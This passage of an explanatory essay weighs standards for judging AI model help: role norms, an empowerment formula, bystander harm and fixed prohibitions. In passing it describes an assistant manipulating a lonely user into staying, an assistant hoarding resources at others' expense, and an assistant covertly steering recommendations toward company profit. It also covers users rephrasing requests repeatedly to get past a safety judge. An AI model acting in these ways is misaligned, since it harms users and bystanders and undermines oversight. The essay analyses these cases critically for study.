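Two raters could reach a kappa of 1 and still make the same mistake. Suppose both see only the last message of each conversation and flag every reply in which the assistant suggests coming back tomorrow. If the user is lonely and has been talking to the assistant all evening, the suggestion may well be manipulation to keep him on the site. If the user is learning Spanish vocabulary, it is good advice, and both raters would be wrong to flag it.

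### A standard for each role

People judge each other partly by the norms of their roles, or *relational norms*. A tutor is expected to guide a pupil with questions rather than write the essay, while a ghostwriter is expected to write the text for the client. A developer could apply relational norms to an assistant, so that "helping" means doing what a good tutor would do in a tutoring product and what a good writing tool would do in a writing product.

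The main context needed is the assistant's role, which someone can often specify before the conversation starts. OpenAI's algebra example works because the developer has said the assistant is a tutor. The judge then doesn't need to know how the boy's writing will turn out, because tutors and teachers have already worked out what usually helps a pupil.

A general-purpose assistant has no such role, and the same user might want a tutor now and a writing tool an hour later without saying so. If the schoolboy chooses the role himself, he can choose "writing tool" even for schoolwork, but if his school chooses it, he is stuck with a tutor even when he needs to send a polite email to his landlord.

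Roles can also permit too much. The man who sold water to the hiker in the desert behaved as a seller, since sellers usually charge what buyers will pay. When a developer invents a role, such as an AI companion that also recommends products, no established custom shows how to fill it well. Someone still has to decide whether the role itself is fair to the user.

### Increasing what people can do

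Another approach tries to avoid deciding what is good for the user. An assistant could instead increase the user's *empowerment*, their ability to affect what happens. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, define it for a person who starts in situation $s$ as

$$E = I(A;\, S_H \mid s)$$

Here $A$ is the person's sequence of actions over the next $H$ steps, and $S_H$ is the situation at the end. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the actions reveals about that situation.

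Suppose someone chooses each of four doors equally often. If each door leads to a different room, her empowerment is 2 bits. If two of the doors lead to the same room, her empowerment falls to 1.5 bits. If all four lead to one room, it is zero, because her choice makes no difference to where she ends up. An assistant that unlocks rooms can raise her empowerment without knowing which room she wants.

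*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applied the idea to programming. The researchers fine-tuned language models on 4,138 examples built from Codeforces submissions and tested them as assistants to a simulated programmer. With three of the smaller models, the programmer solved about 17 to 18% of the problems on the first attempt. The empowerment method did better than every alternative they tried on this measure and a related pass rate. But solving more problems with an assistant doesn't show that a programmer is learning, as Shen and Tamkin found with their quiz.

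For the schoolboy, the result depends on how far ahead the calculation looks. Say a finished essay lets him choose freely between two ways of spending the evening, worth 1 bit, while writing it himself leaves him no choice. By next year, relying on the assistant leaves him with two courses he could manage, also worth 1 bit, and practice would have left him with eight, worth 3 bits. If next year counts for a fraction $\gamma$ of tonight, the finished essay empowers him more when

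$$1 + \gamma > 3\gamma \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \gamma < 0.5$$

The developer chooses $\gamma$ and the number of steps, and has to predict what the boy could do next year either way, which requires the same missing comparison as before.

Having more options is also not always better for someone. A man trying to stop gambling may ask an assistant to block every betting site on his phone. This reduces his options tonight, but it is the help he wants. The formula also uses the actions people actually take, so a person's empowerment falls to zero if she decides to always pick the same door, even if the other three rooms are open to her.

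### When helping one person takes options from another

Empowerment can also benefit the user while harming someone else. Yang and colleagues give the example of an assistant that keeps booking scarce meeting rooms for a manager, leaving the rest of the team nowhere to meet. The assistant can do this without intending harm, because its objective doesn't include the options other people lose.

They tested this in simulated grids with three agents. A user and a bystander each try to reach a goal, which then reappears somewhere else, and an assistant moves boxes that can block their way. The researchers trained the assistant to increase the user's empowerment and then measured the bystander's. They compared it with the bystander's empowerment under a *reference* assistant, for instance one that acts at random:

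$$D_B = J_B(\text{reference}) - J_B(\text{trained})$$

$J_B$ is the bystander's empowerment summed over the episode, with later steps counting for less. A positive $D_B$ means the trained assistant disempowered the bystander. This happened in 27% to 96% of the grids, depending on the set-up.

The researchers also prove a condition under which the bystander must lose empowerment. Suppose the trained assistant takes more of the actions that help the user at the bystander's expense. If those extra actions reduce the bystander's empowerment by at least 2 bits in total, and everything else the assistant does restores at most 1.5 bits, the bystander ends up with less. This condition is little more than addition, so the simulations are more informative. In the same grids, the rate of disempowerment varied greatly with the assistant's objective, and a more capable assistant did not always do more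 damage. A better objective might therefore let a capable assistant help the user with less harm to others.

The bystanders in these grids never learned to work around the assistant, though colleagues with nowhere to meet probably would. The label also depends on what the assistant is compared with. An assistant that pushes boxes at random may often block the bystander. A trained assistant that blocks her slightly less would count as empowering her compared with the random one, but might count as disempowering her compared with no assistant.

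The schoolboy's use of the assistant can also affect bystanders. If his school gives a scholarship for the best history essay, a classmate who wrote hers without help may lose it to him. A developer could include her empowerment in the objective, with some weight. But the assistant would have to know that she and the scholarship exist, and the boy has little reason to mention either.

### The case for a few fixed prohibitions

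All these standards require the assistant or a judge to work out something about the situation, and a dishonest user can interfere with that. Suppose that of every 1,000 people who make a certain request, 999 have a good reason and gain 1 each, while the other would do damage of 10,000. Suppose also that a judge who considers each case lets all the honest people through and catches the dishonest one 95% of the time. The benefit is then 999 and the average damage is 500, so judging each case looks better than refusing everyone.

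Now suppose the dishonest person can rephrase the request and try 20 times. If the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

The average damage rises to about 6,400, and refusing everyone is better. A fixed prohibition makes sense where one mistake does great harm and people can keep trying, even though it is wrong for most of the people it affects. Recognizing which requests it covers still takes judgement, but claims about who is asking cannot change the answer.

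OpenAI limits its root rules mostly to prohibitions of this sort, such as helping to make biological weapons, and leaves as much as possible to defaults that people can change. Anthropic's constitution relies more on explaining its reasons but keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. OpenAI also argues that written rules give the public something specific to dispute, whereas a model told only to "be helpful and safe" would decide for itself what that means. This is a good argument for publishing rules, but it applies equally to defaults.

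Prohibitions also introduce a bias, because they favor inaction. OpenAI tells the assistant to default to inaction when two root rules conflict. That is sensible for an agent about to delete someone's files, but it would leave the hiker in the desert without water. A ban on writing essays for students would not help much either, because the assistant would still have to identify the students, and some of them need a model essay to learn from.

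"Exploiting" may be easier to prohibit as an aim than as an act. OpenAI absolutely prohibits the assistant from pursuing revenue, but allows it to recommend a paid plan when that clearly suits the user. A judge couldn't tell from one such recommendation whether the assistant was serving the user or the company. A developer could find out by running the same conversation many times and changing only which plan makes the company more money. If the recommendations shift toward the more profitable plan, the assistant is breaking the rule, even if some users were happy with the plan they bought.
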